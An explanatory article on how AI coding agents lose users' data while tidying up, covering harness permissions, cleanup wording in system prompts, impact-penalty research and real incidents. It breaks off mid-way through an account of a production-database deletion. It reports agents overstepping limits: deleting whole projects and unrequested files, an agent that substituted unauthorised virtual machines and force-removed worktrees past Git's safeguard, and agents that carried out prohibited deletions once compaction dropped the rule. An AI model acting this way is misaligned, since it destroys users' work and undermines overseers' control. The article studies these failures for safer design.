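# Cleanup and leave-no-trace instructions as a cause of data loss by AI agents

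## What cleanup instructions ask an AI agent to do

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. Most agents write and repair software, often on their users' own machines. As they work, they create test scripts, install packages, start programs and edit files, and developers and users often tell them to tidy up afterwards. Tidying up means deleting and reverting, and agents have destroyed valuable data while doing it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code.

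### How an agent acts on a computer

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to act. The harness is the program that runs the agent's tool calls and applies permission rules. The model writes a structured request, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next request. A session can include hundreds of these cycles.

Zhong and colleagues divide the tools that agents use to access files into two kinds. Built-in tools each do one fixed job, such as reading or editing a file, and the harness can check every call against a rule about which folders the agent may access. The shell tool runs any command a person could type at a terminal, with the user's own privileges, and the rules for built-in tools do not cover it. Few harnesses have a dedicated delete tool. Among the six in the study, only Cursor has one, although the editing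 tool in OpenAI's Codex can also remove a file. Agents therefore do much of their deleting through shell commands such as `rm`, which deletes a file immediately instead of moving it to a recycle bin. With the options `-rf`, it deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt.

Permission modes determine how much cleanup an agent can do without a person's consent. A user can put an agent in a read-only mode, in which it answers questions and makes plans but changes nothing. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, by default asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. These prompts offer limited protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them and that many users stop reading them closely after a while. In Anthropic's "auto mode", a second model replaces the user as approver and reviews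 the riskier actions before they run.

A sandbox limits which files, processes and networks an agent can reach. The default `workspace-write` mode of OpenAI's Codex keeps network access off and requires approval for edits outside the workspace, the folder in which the agent is working. An agent with full access can run any command without prompts or a sandbox, which users call "YOLO mode". Claude Code has a flag that turns off every prompt, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and its sandbox is off unless the user opts in. Even when a sandbox is on, it gives limited protection against bad cleanup, because the project that the agent is tidying is inside it.

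The other safeguard people tend to count on is version control, usually Git, which keeps a history of a project's files. A commit is a saved snapshot in that history, and a person can normally recover a committed file after someone deletes it. Uncommitted changes are not yet in the history and exist only in the working folder. An untracked file is one that Git has never recorded, so Git has no copy of it. The commands `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --` discard uncommitted changes by overwriting files with an earlier saved version. `git clean` deletes untracked files, which can include both a throwaway script that an agent wrote a minute ago and a chapter that the user began this morning.

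### The footprint principle

An agent's footprint is everything it adds, changes, acquires or leaves running while doing a task. Under the footprint principle, an agent should keep its footprint as small as the task allows. Some researchers have tried to express this as a numerical penalty on an agent's impact, but developers of today's agents mostly state it in plain language.

The principle is meant to stop agents from accumulating resources and to spare users side effects they did not ask for. An agent that gathers computing power, credentials or permissions beyond its needs becomes harder to oversee and shut down. Both aims appear in the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). In the version of 27 October 2025, one rule bars the model from pursuing "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources" as a goal. Another requires it to minimise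 side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer approaches it can easily reverse.

These purposes call for different kinds of cleanup. Giving up an extra permission or a borrowed credential serves the first and destroys nobody's work. Deleting scratch files serves only the second, since a forgotten test script doesn't give an agent control over anything. Deletion, the riskiest part of cleanup, therefore has little to do with the more serious reason for keeping a footprint small.

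Deletion is also part of an agent's footprint. OpenAI's list of example side effects includes "Deleting files on a user's computer", along with spending money and sending emails, but not creating a local file. The list is only illustrative, so the omission is weak evidence, but it fits how most users would rank the two, since an unexpected file is a nuisance and an unexpected deletion can be a disaster.

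Backups protect against bad deletions, but they also leave more data on the disk. Before an irreversible step, OpenAI recommends backing up the current state, trying the step as a dry run and documenting what the agent did. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, lists "creating defensive git-branch backups" as an example of an unrequested action and advises developers to set explicit limits on such behaviour. An agent under a strict instruction to leave nothing behind would have a reason to skip the backup that makes its cleanup safe.

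### Three instructions in one phrase

"Leave no trace" conflates three instructions that have quite different requirements. Suppose an agent needs to fix a bug in a folder that contains ten of the user's files.

An agent might have been told to add little. In that case, it tests a fix with a command that writes nothing to disk, or it edits an existing file, so it has nothing to delete at the end.

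Suppose an agent writes three temporary scripts alongside ten existing files and is told to remove what it added. It must then delete three of the thirteen files. The deletion is destructive, but it is limited to those three files if the agent has an accurate list of what it made.

An instruction to restore what was there before is wider again. Restoration means putting a system back into an earlier state, as distinct from removing named items. The agent has to know what the earlier state was and then reverse every difference from it, and some of the differences may not be its own. If the user corrected a paragraph in one of the ten files while the agent was working, a faithful return to the starting state wipes out the correction. (Taken literally it would also wipe out the bug fix, so anyone who gives this instruction must have some unstated exception in mind.)

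Cleanup can go wrong in two directions. Residue is what remains when the agent does too little: things the agent created that nobody wants once the task is done. Collateral loss is the destruction of things that were not the agent's to remove. It covers lost contents as well as lost files. The folder gives these results:

| What the agent does | Residue | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|
| Works without creating any files | None | None |
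| Creates three scripts and leaves them | 3 files | None |
| Deletes two of its three scripts | 1 file | None |
| Deletes its three scripts and nothing else | None | None |
| Deletes every file with "test" in its name, including one of the user's | None | 1 file |
| Empties the folder | None | 10 files |
| Restores a copy of the folder from before the user's correction | None | The correction |

Someone who checks only for anything the agent left behind cannot tell the last four rows apart. They would pass an agent that emptied the folder and fail one that left a single harmless script.

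Leaving an ordinary file behind is also much easier to fix than deleting one by mistake. The user can delete three leftover scripts in a few seconds but can't recover ten deleted files that had no other copy. An agent that is unsure whether a file is its own therefore does better to leave it. Other leftovers can be more serious, since a rented server left running costs money by the hour and a leftover credential can be stolen.

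### How developers word the instructions

Published prompts contain all three instructions, often in the system prompt, the standing text that a harness gives the model before the user's request. OpenAI publishes prompts for Codex. Anthropic does not publish its system prompt for Claude Code, but users have posted copies, and *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) explains that parts of it are visible while the program runs.

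One such copy from December 2025, *Claude Code System Prompt*, has an "add little" rule: "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal." An agent can follow this rule without deleting anything.

The clearest instruction to remove things is a sample sentence in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's general guide for developers. If the agent creates temporary files, scripts or helper files, it should "clean up these files by removing them at the end of the task". Anthropic offers the sentence to developers who want fewer new files left behind, but notes that such files can improve the agent's work by serving as a scratchpad. The sentence was already in Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* in August 2025 and has remained in use through several generations of models. The wording is fairly careful, since it covers only temporary files that the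 agent created and does not require the agent to restore anything. However, it gives no guidance on how to identify those files or what to do when the agent is unsure about one.

A Codex prompt from May 2025, reproduced in *System Prompt of Codex*, comes closer to specifying an end state. After committing its changes, the agent had to meet this requirement: "You must leave your worktree in a clean state." The worktree is the working folder, and it is clean in Git when it contains no uncommitted changes and no untracked files. The requirement therefore covers the whole folder, including changes the agent didn't make. If the user has left an unfinished note there, the agent can comply by committing the note, which the user may not want, or by deleting it, which is worse. The rule probably did little harm in the containers the prompt refers to, which are sealed environments where a user is unlikely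 to keep unsaved work, but it would be dangerous on a user's laptop.

The later prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* is for an agent running on a user's computer and makes the opposite assumption, that the worktree may well be dirty. Its central rule is: "NEVER revert existing changes you did not make unless explicitly requested." The agent should ignore unrelated changes in other files. If unexpected changes appear while it is working, it should stop at once and ask the user. OpenAI also rules out `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --` unless the user has requested or approved them. The rule against reverting was still in the Codex prompt files that Tech Dev Notes reproduced in August 2026.

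Claude Code's comparable rules depend on how hard an action is to undo. Version 2.0, from September 2025, had a rule against destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. A copy of the system prompt from early 2026, ironblue.pages.dev's *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, has a longer passage under which the agent may freely take local, reversible actions but should check with the user before doing anything hard to reverse. The stated reason is that pausing to check causes little delay compared with the harm that losing work can do.

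### Whether the rules have an order

Several of these documents contain both kinds of rule. In the early 2026 copy of the Claude Code prompt, the passage on checking with the user comes shortly after a sentence that permits deletion: "If you are certain that something is unused, you can delete it completely." That sentence is more about dead code than files on a disk, but it lets the agent rely on its own certainty, regardless of who made the thing being deleted.

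The overlap is more direct in Anthropic's general guide, which has both the cleanup sentence and a sample prompt, written with Claude Opus 4.6 in mind, that tells the agent to ask before destructive operations. "Deleting files or branches" is the first example, with no exception for files the agent created, and the sample ends by warning the agent not to discard unfamiliar files that may be work in progress. A developer who pastes both texts into one prompt has told the agent to delete its temporary files and also to ask before deleting files. The sensible reading is that the agent may delete only its own scratch files without asking, but it has to infer this. Anthropic could have settled the matter with one line, like the one in the same guide saying that its sample rule on payments overrides the sample on destructive actions.

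OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules. The rule on side effects sits at the "root" level, which neither developers nor users can override, while a request to tidy up comes from a developer or a user and so ranks below it. Where two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. Both provisions favour leaving clutter behind over causing unintended loss, which seems right. They don't settle every case, though, because the side-effect rule applies within the scope of action that the user and the model have agreed, and a cleanup instruction helps to set that scope. An agent that takes "clean up my desktop" as permission to delete every file on it (OpenAI's own example of a misunderstood task) has misjudged what the user agreed to, rather than put a lower rule above a higher one.

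Developers have since moved towards shorter prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Thariq Shihipar, 2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Shihipar says the early prompts were strict partly to prevent worst cases "such as deleting files", and that newer models can rely on judgement for much of what the rules covered. That may well be true, but coding evaluations are weak evidence for it where deletion is concerned, since a test of whether the code works may not detect a missing file elsewhere.

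Newer prompts often keep only a single test for when an agent should stop and ask. In July 2026 a frustrated user, elliotmilco, posted *Proceed Without Asking*, which includes a paragraph that Claude Code had quoted from its own system prompt. It says the agent should proceed without asking on reversible actions that follow from the request, and "stop only for destructive actions" or for real changes of scope. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has a similar sample, with a pause before "irreversible or destructive actions". Both wordings are awkward to apply to deleting a scratch file. If no copy is kept, the deletion is irreversible, so the agent should stop and ask, but a cleanup instruction is meant to spare the user that routine chore.

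## Why returning to the starting state is not the same as doing little harm

Several years before developers put footprint rules into prompts, reinforcement learning researchers tried to write such a rule as a formula. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. It has no common sense to correct for a badly worded goal, so its behaviour shows what the goal, taken literally, rewards. Several plausible formulas for "change as little as possible" rewarded the agent for destroying things.

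### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of an impact penalty. At every step the agent receives:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and the weight β sets how much that matters compared with the task. The weight is meant to allow damage that the task requires. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and a large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. An agent crossing a room saves only a few steps by taking a path that breaks a vase, so the penalty should make it go around.

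The baseline can be any of three states:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at all.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

If only the agent acts and nothing changes by itself, the starting state and the inaction baseline are identical. They differ as soon as somebody else is also making changes.

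### One folder, three baselines

Suppose a folder holds ten of the user's files. An agent creates three temporary files and the document the user asked for. Meanwhile, the user saves two new files, so the folder now holds sixteen.

Let the agent earn 1 point at the moment it saves the deliverable. Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, it loses 0.1 at the end for every file by which the folder differs from the baseline. Under stepwise inaction it pays as it goes, losing 0.1 for every file it creates or deletes. The scores depend on what it does next:

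| After saving the deliverable, the agent | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything in place | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Deletes its three temporary files | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Deletes its temporary files and the user's two new files | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Deletes its temporary files and the deliverable | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Deletes all six new files | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

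The user wants the outcome in the second row, and none of the baselines ranks it highest.

If the starting state is the baseline, the agent does best by deleting everything that appeared after it began, including the user's two files. This is interference, meaning the agent reverses other people's changes to keep the world near the baseline.

The inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, protects the user's new files because the user would have saved them anyway. But the deliverable would not exist under that baseline, so it counts as a deviation. The agent collects its point for producing the deliverable, then deletes it to reduce its measured impact. Undoing the effects of its own earlier actions for this purpose is called offsetting.

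Under stepwise inaction, the agent has already incurred a penalty for creating its temporary files, and deleting them would only increase it, so the agent leaves them in place. This is untidy, but it is the only one of the three top-scoring outcomes in which nobody loses anything.

### Sushi and vases

Krakovna and colleagues produced both kinds of bad behaviour in gridworlds, small simulated floor plans on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. The starting state can't be restored once the person has eaten the sushi, so agents with a starting-state penalty took the dish off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted, while an agent with no penalty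 scored 0.8.

Another belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. An intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline for the rest of the 20-step episode, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, earned the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. With the stepwise inaction baseline, it left the vase safe in every version, because it was penalized for the rescue only once, at the step where it earned the reward.

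Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and reported results for the value that worked best, averaged over 20 runs. A badly chosen weight therefore does not explain these failures.

The starting-state baseline did well in the vase world because the vase was intact at the start. It works less well for the folder, where a deliverable is something new and so deviates from both the starting state and the inaction baseline. Most of the work people give to agents involves making something new.

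### Which changes should cost most

Counting files treats a lost thesis and a leftover script alike. A better measure of deviation would charge more for the thesis. Krakovna and colleagues base theirs on reachability, written R(x; y), which expresses how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by a factor γ for every step the journey takes, and is 0 if there is no route. Relative reachability compares the current state s with the baseline state s′ across every possible state z:

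d(s; s′) = average over all z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The measure calculates how much each state's reachability has fallen compared with the baseline, counting states that have become easier to reach as zero. The penalty is the average of these values across all states.

This measure penalizes deleting a user's file far more than leaving a temporary one behind. In a simplified folder, a state is just a list of which files exist, the agent can create or delete a temporary file in one step, and nobody can recreate a user's file once it is gone. Deleting one of the user's files makes every state that contains it permanently unreachable, which is half of all possible states. Leaving one temporary file makes no state unreachable and puts half of them one step further away. With γ at 0.99, a value used in the experiments, one extra step reduces a state's reachability by 1%, so the penalty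 for deleting the user's file is a hundred times the penalty for leaving the temporary file. With γ at 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and leaving the temporary file carries no penalty.

Setting γ to 1 also stopped the agent from offsetting in the vase world, even under the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent incurred no penalty for it and had nothing to offset. The same applies to the deliverable in the folder. A penalty only on irreversible change would protect the user's files and the deliverable, but it would give the agent no reason to tidy up, so someone would have to ask for that separately.

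With a simpler measure, the penalty depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does one thing it cannot reverse, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no greater than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that the agent has to push aside on the way to its goal. Pushing the box into a corner is much worse than pushing it to the right, but both moves make the exact baseline unreachable. With the simpler measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines, while with relative reachability it took the longer, safer path. By the same logic, an agent whose only aim was to restore a folder exactly would have no further reason to be careful once it had permanently lost one file.

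Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by what the agent is able to achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one. For each auxiliary goal i, the value Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could eventually collect towards that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up the changes:

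penalty(s, a) = sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The agent scales this penalty, multiplies it by a weight, and subtracts the result from its task reward. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. As few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects in a gridworld, apparently because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others. The weight has to be chosen carefully, because the agent never went to its goal square when the weight was above 1.

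Turner and colleagues tested the method with different baselines in five gridworlds. With the stepwise inaction baseline, it passed all five. With the starting state as the baseline, it blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and with the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt. They changed only the baseline between these runs, so the results are good evidence that the choice of baseline causes interference (blocking the pallet) and offsetting (putting the vase back).

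The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling its off-switch. Penalizing gains also suits the more serious purpose of the footprint principle, since an administrator's password or a large sum of money would increase an agent's ability to pursue many goals.

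### When undoing is what the user wants

Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting by removing nearly every reason to undo anything, which goes too far. Suppose an agent starts a test server that will run until someone stops it. To catch delayed effects like this, the designer can have the agent predict what would follow if it did nothing from then on. The agent then receives the penalty for the server's future effects when it starts the server. After that, the running server is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by switching it off.

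Stopping the server and deleting the deliverable are both offsetting, because each reverses the agent's own earlier action. The user wants the server stopped but the document kept, since the document was the purpose of the task and the server was only a means to it. No baseline includes that information, but the task reward can. In the folder example, the agent earned its point when it saved the deliverable, whatever happened to the file later. If it earns the point only when the deliverable still exists at the end, deleting the deliverable along with the temporary files scores 0 under the inaction baseline instead of 1.0. Deleting only the temporary files still scores 0.9, which is now the highest score and the result the user wanted.

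The change does not address interference. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent now scores highest, at 0.9, by keeping the deliverable and deleting the user's two files.

Some tasks give rewards only at particular moments, and a designer may not be able to change that. The designer can instead restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. The deliverable then becomes part of the new baseline and is safe. Any temporary file that still exists at that moment also becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has a reason to tidy up before it delivers but not afterwards.

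Both remedies rely on the inaction baseline, which is what would have happened without the agent. This is hard to know outside a simulation. Krakovna and colleagues could work it out because they had a perfect model of their gridworlds. Nobody has such a model of a shared computer, although a record of who created each file would be a rough substitute.

Even an agent rewarded for lasting results can do harm to offset their side effects. Arbital's *Low impact*, a reference article on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical advanced AI that must cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The cure lowers the world's death rate, which counts as a large impact, so the AI kills enough people to bring the rate back to where it was. Cancer stays cured throughout, so a reward that counted only cancer cases would not fall. In a more ordinary case, an agent might correct a billing error and then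 alter other entries to keep total revenue the same.

Arbital argues that the obvious repair, exempting everything that follows from completing the task, allows too much. If the task is to paint cars pink and the agent uses paint made of self-replicating machines, the machines' later spread also follows from the task and would be exempt. Deciding which consequences are welcome requires knowing what people value, and impact penalties were attractive because they seemed not to require that knowledge. Arbital suggests a more modest use of the impact measure, which is to identify a plan's largest effects so that the operators can decide whether to allow each one.

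### Checking for a way back before acting

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different problem. A robot learning a skill has to practise it many times, and somebody usually has to put everything back between attempts. The method trains two policies, which are rules for picking an action in each situation. A forward policy learns the task while a reset policy, trained alongside it, learns to return to a typical starting state.

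The program also uses the reset policy to screen the forward policy's actions. As the reset policy trains, it learns to estimate how well it could recover from any action in any state. If the estimate for the forward policy's next action is below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. If the reset policy fails to return to the starting state after a set number of attempts, the program requests a hard reset, in which someone restores the environment by hand.

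Most of the experiments used twenty estimates and aborted if any was too low, because a single estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. With only one estimate, the system failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many hard resets.

The method worked well in simulation. On the pushing task, where a puck could slide permanently out of reach, it eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many hard resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training and earned a higher reward, because it no longer wasted training time at the bottom. In a small gridworld, raising the abort threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the time needed to solve the task.

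The resets in "Leave No Trace" would be a poor model for cleanup, despite the paper's title. They return the environment to its starting state, which is reasonable when a robot is practising alone but would interfere with other people's work in a shared folder. They also undo the task. In one experiment the robot learns to catch a ball in a cup, and after each success the reset policy takes the ball out so that the robot can try again. An agent that reset a user's files in this way would delete the work it had been asked to produce.

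Early aborts transfer better to agents that work with files. The check would let an agent create a temporary script, which it can easily remove, but stop it from deleting the only copy of a file. In the published algorithm, however, only the forward policy's actions have to pass the check, and the reset policy acts freely. When an agent tidies a computer, the reset is the dangerous part, so it needs the check at least as much as the forward actions do.

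Learning such a check by trial and error would also risk damage because, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. They treated all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a glass does more harm than pushing a block out of reach.

### From formulas to instructions in plain language

None of these penalties can be applied directly to an agent on a real computer. Exact relative reachability compares every possible state with every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that impact measures need states the agent can observe, but advanced agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe.

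Recent work on language-model agents uses parts of this idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by comparing an agent's proposed actions with a cautious default, such as doing nothing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a similar term in a theoretical design.

Other researchers also check whether an action can be reversed, but use explicit rules instead of a learned estimate. *POLAR* (2026) searches for actions that would reverse a tool call and gives the call a score. An exact inverse keeps its full weight, an action that only compensates loses a share for what it fails to restore, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by how much effort it would take to undo them, from none to a permanent effect that no further action can repair.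 Both schemes treat creating a scratch file as minor, unlike deleting a file that has no copy.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) assesses side effects by whether the user authorised them, rather than against a baseline state. In its benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised action.

Everyday instructions also imply baselines, so the lessons about baselines carry over more easily than the formulas do. "Put everything back as it was" makes the starting state the baseline. "Leave it as if you had never been here" is closer to the inaction baseline, which protects the user's new files but not the deliverable. "Don't make unnecessary changes" is closest to stepwise inaction. Anthropic's sample sentence about removing temporary files implies no baseline, since it specifies things to delete instead of a state to reach.

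The gridworld incentives apply less well to a language model following a prompt, which does not add up points and normally infers that the user wants to keep the document they asked for. Deliberate offsetting of the gridworld kind therefore seems unlikely. It would be more plausible if a developer trained an agent with an automatic grader that compared the final folder with a snapshot from the start, because training would then include a numerical penalty for departing from the starting state.

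An agent can interfere without a bad incentive. The gridworld agent removed the sushi because it was rewarded for doing so, but a language-model agent can delete a user's new file because it doesn't know where the file came from, or because the command it uses to restore the starting state covers more than its own changes. In *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, a reset task tells the agent to clear a news app's search history after it has searched for a share price. That removes every search in the history, not just the agent's own, which is fine on a test phone but would annoy the owner of a personal phone.

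Agents are also bad at restoring an earlier state. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer through its screen could return from a faulty state to an earlier one. A recovery counted as successful only if the screen matched and the remaining steps of the original task still worked, because a hidden settings file can change while the screen looks the same. Without explicit instructions to recover, the agents rarely tried to go back, and the best open model tested, EvoCUA-32B, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions raised success by about 18 percentage points on average, but no model became reliable. The study used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer ones may well do better.

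Restoring a file exactly to its starting state can destroy work done since. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had a program edit a text file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then tried three ways of undoing the program's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later work in every trial. A guarded version, which restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the program's edit, preserved the later work by leaving the file as it was. A three-way merge, which compares both sets of changes with the saved copy, removed only the program's edit when the other person had changed a different paragraph. When both had changed the same line, the merge also left the file as it was.

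The same thing happened in a database. A program created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the program then deleted the table as cleanup. This returned the database exactly to its original state but destroyed the row the other user had added.

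## How an agent decides which things are its own to remove

An agent told to remove what it created has to identify those things, but an ordinary computer doesn't record which ones the agent made. The file system stores an owner for every file, but an agent runs under the user's account, so its scratch files have the same owner as the user's documents. Git stores an author for every commit, but temporary scripts usually aren't committed. Unless the agent keeps its own list, it has to guess from a file's name, location, age or apparent disuse, or from what it remembers of the session.

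### Names, places, dates and disuse

Names mislead agents because people use the same words for temporary things and for important ones. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, deleted a folder called `.git.bak` during a cleanup. The ending `.bak` marks a backup, which can look like clutter, but this folder held the project's local commit history, which then survived only in a file-system snapshot. In another report, Gemini CLI compared some data files and then deleted the user's files whose names ended in `_new.json`, although the user had told it not to change other files.

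An agent looking for a single item can make the same mistake. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a computing cluster. The agent listed the jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it could have been someone else's. Name similarity is especially weak evidence of ownership on a shared system, where colleagues tend to follow the same naming convention.

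A file's location is good evidence that it belongs to the agent only if nobody else uses that location. People save downloads in temporary folders, and a folder of generated output can contain human work too. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Claude Code changed a generation script so that it automatically deleted 50 vocal samples, destroying seven sessions' worth of the user's curation. The script may be able to generate more samples, but the user would have to choose which ones to keep all over again.

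An agent might treat everything newer than the start of its session as its own. But that includes whatever the user saved during the session, and file dates are unreliable. When Git switches branches, it gives the files it rewrites the current time, so old work looks new. Unpacking an archive often preserves the original dates, so a file extracted a minute ago can look years old.

Dates are even less useful when several agents share a folder. One user in Zhong and colleagues' collection was running five agents and found that something was deleting project files, but could not tell which agent was responsible. An agent in that folder would have just as much trouble telling which of the others had created a file.

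An agent can't conclude that a file is its own just because the file looks unused. Codex deleted a 2,200-line code file that it considered unnecessary, and the user had to recover it from offline backups. Even if an agent searches a project and finds no other code that refers to a file, a person may still open that file by hand or need it later.

### What the agent remembers

Memory of the session is better evidence because it includes the agent's own commands. In a short session, this may be enough to identify files the agent created directly, but not files its tools created as by-products. For example, Claude Code's shell tool left small tracking files in the temporary folder, more than 500 a day in one report, and nothing indicated to the model that they were there.

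In a long session, the agent also loses much of its memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When a session approaches this limit, the harness has a model summarise the work so far and replaces the original text with the summary, a process called compaction.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what these summaries leave out. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program while obeying three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and after ten compactions about two were missing. The rules existed only in the discarded text, but the agents' work was on disk, where they could reread it, so their scores mostly held up.

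Compaction can remove an agent's knowledge of which files it made, just as it can remove rules, though Salle and colleagues didn't test whether agents remembered their own files. This is a problem for cleanup because the files survive compaction, and an agent that reads one again learns what it contains but not who put it there.

Compaction can also remove a user's instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues found that, in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested agents from seven model families and found that those which reliably refused a prohibited action would carry it out once a summary had dropped the rule against it.

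This may have happened to a user of OpenClaw, an AI assistant. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 incidents, when the assistant compacted its context, it lost an instruction to only suggest deletions, and then deleted more than 200 emails. The explanation comes from the user, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes, but it fits the experiments. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier test in which constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction only about 17% of the time. Most of the models in that test, however, were open-weight and had smaller context windows.

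Summaries can also add false information. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked 26,881 summary entries against what the agent's tools had returned. Only 3.4% of entries that recorded exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, lacked support, but up to 67.7% of entries that listed remaining work had no source in the tool results or the previous summary. The model writing the summary had inferred them, and the agent could not tell these inferences from established facts. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry.

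After its context has been summarised, an agent may have the right filenames but be wrong about what to do with the files. If the summary lists "remove leftover data files" as remaining work, the agent cannot determine whether the user asked for this or the summariser added it as a plausible next step.

### The wrong virtual machines

An exact list of what to remove doesn't protect other data if the agent departs from it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes a case involving virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on physical ones. It occurred during the company's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family.

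A user authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. The agent looked for them in one namespace, a section of the system with its own set of names, and didn't find them. It substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed active processes and force-removed worktrees. Later it acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected.

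The agent could have destroyed any data the processes had not yet saved and any uncommitted changes in the worktrees. Git normally refuses to remove an extra worktree that contains modified or untracked files, but the agent bypassed this protection by forcing the removal. OpenAI does not say whether anyone recovered the work on machine 6.

The agent did not need to infer ownership here, because the user had named the machines. If the agent couldn't find those names, the machines could have been in another namespace, someone could have deleted them already, or the user could have mistyped. None of these is a reason to think the user meant machines 5, 6 and 7.

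OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish the task and to its reading instructions too permissively, assuming that an action is allowed unless clearly prohibited. For deletion, it is safer to assume that anything not on the list stays. OpenAI found that such behaviour was more common in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, but still rare overall. The case is one example picked out by an automated monitor, so it shows that a capable model can make this mistake but not how often it happens.

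### An accurate record of the wrong things

In the DataTalks.Club incident of February 2026, the agent destroyed a live system by following a proper ownership record. DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, managed the course platform with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from configuration files.

Terraform keeps a state file listing the real servers, databases and networks it manages. `terraform apply` creates anything that the configuration describes but the state file lacks, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file.

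Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. He was using Claude Code to add a second website to the Terraform project that ran the course platform. The agent had advised him to keep the two separate.
2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. With no record of the existing infrastructure, Terraform began to build all of it again.
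3. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed. He told the agent to use Amazon's command-line tool to work out which resources were new and delete only those.
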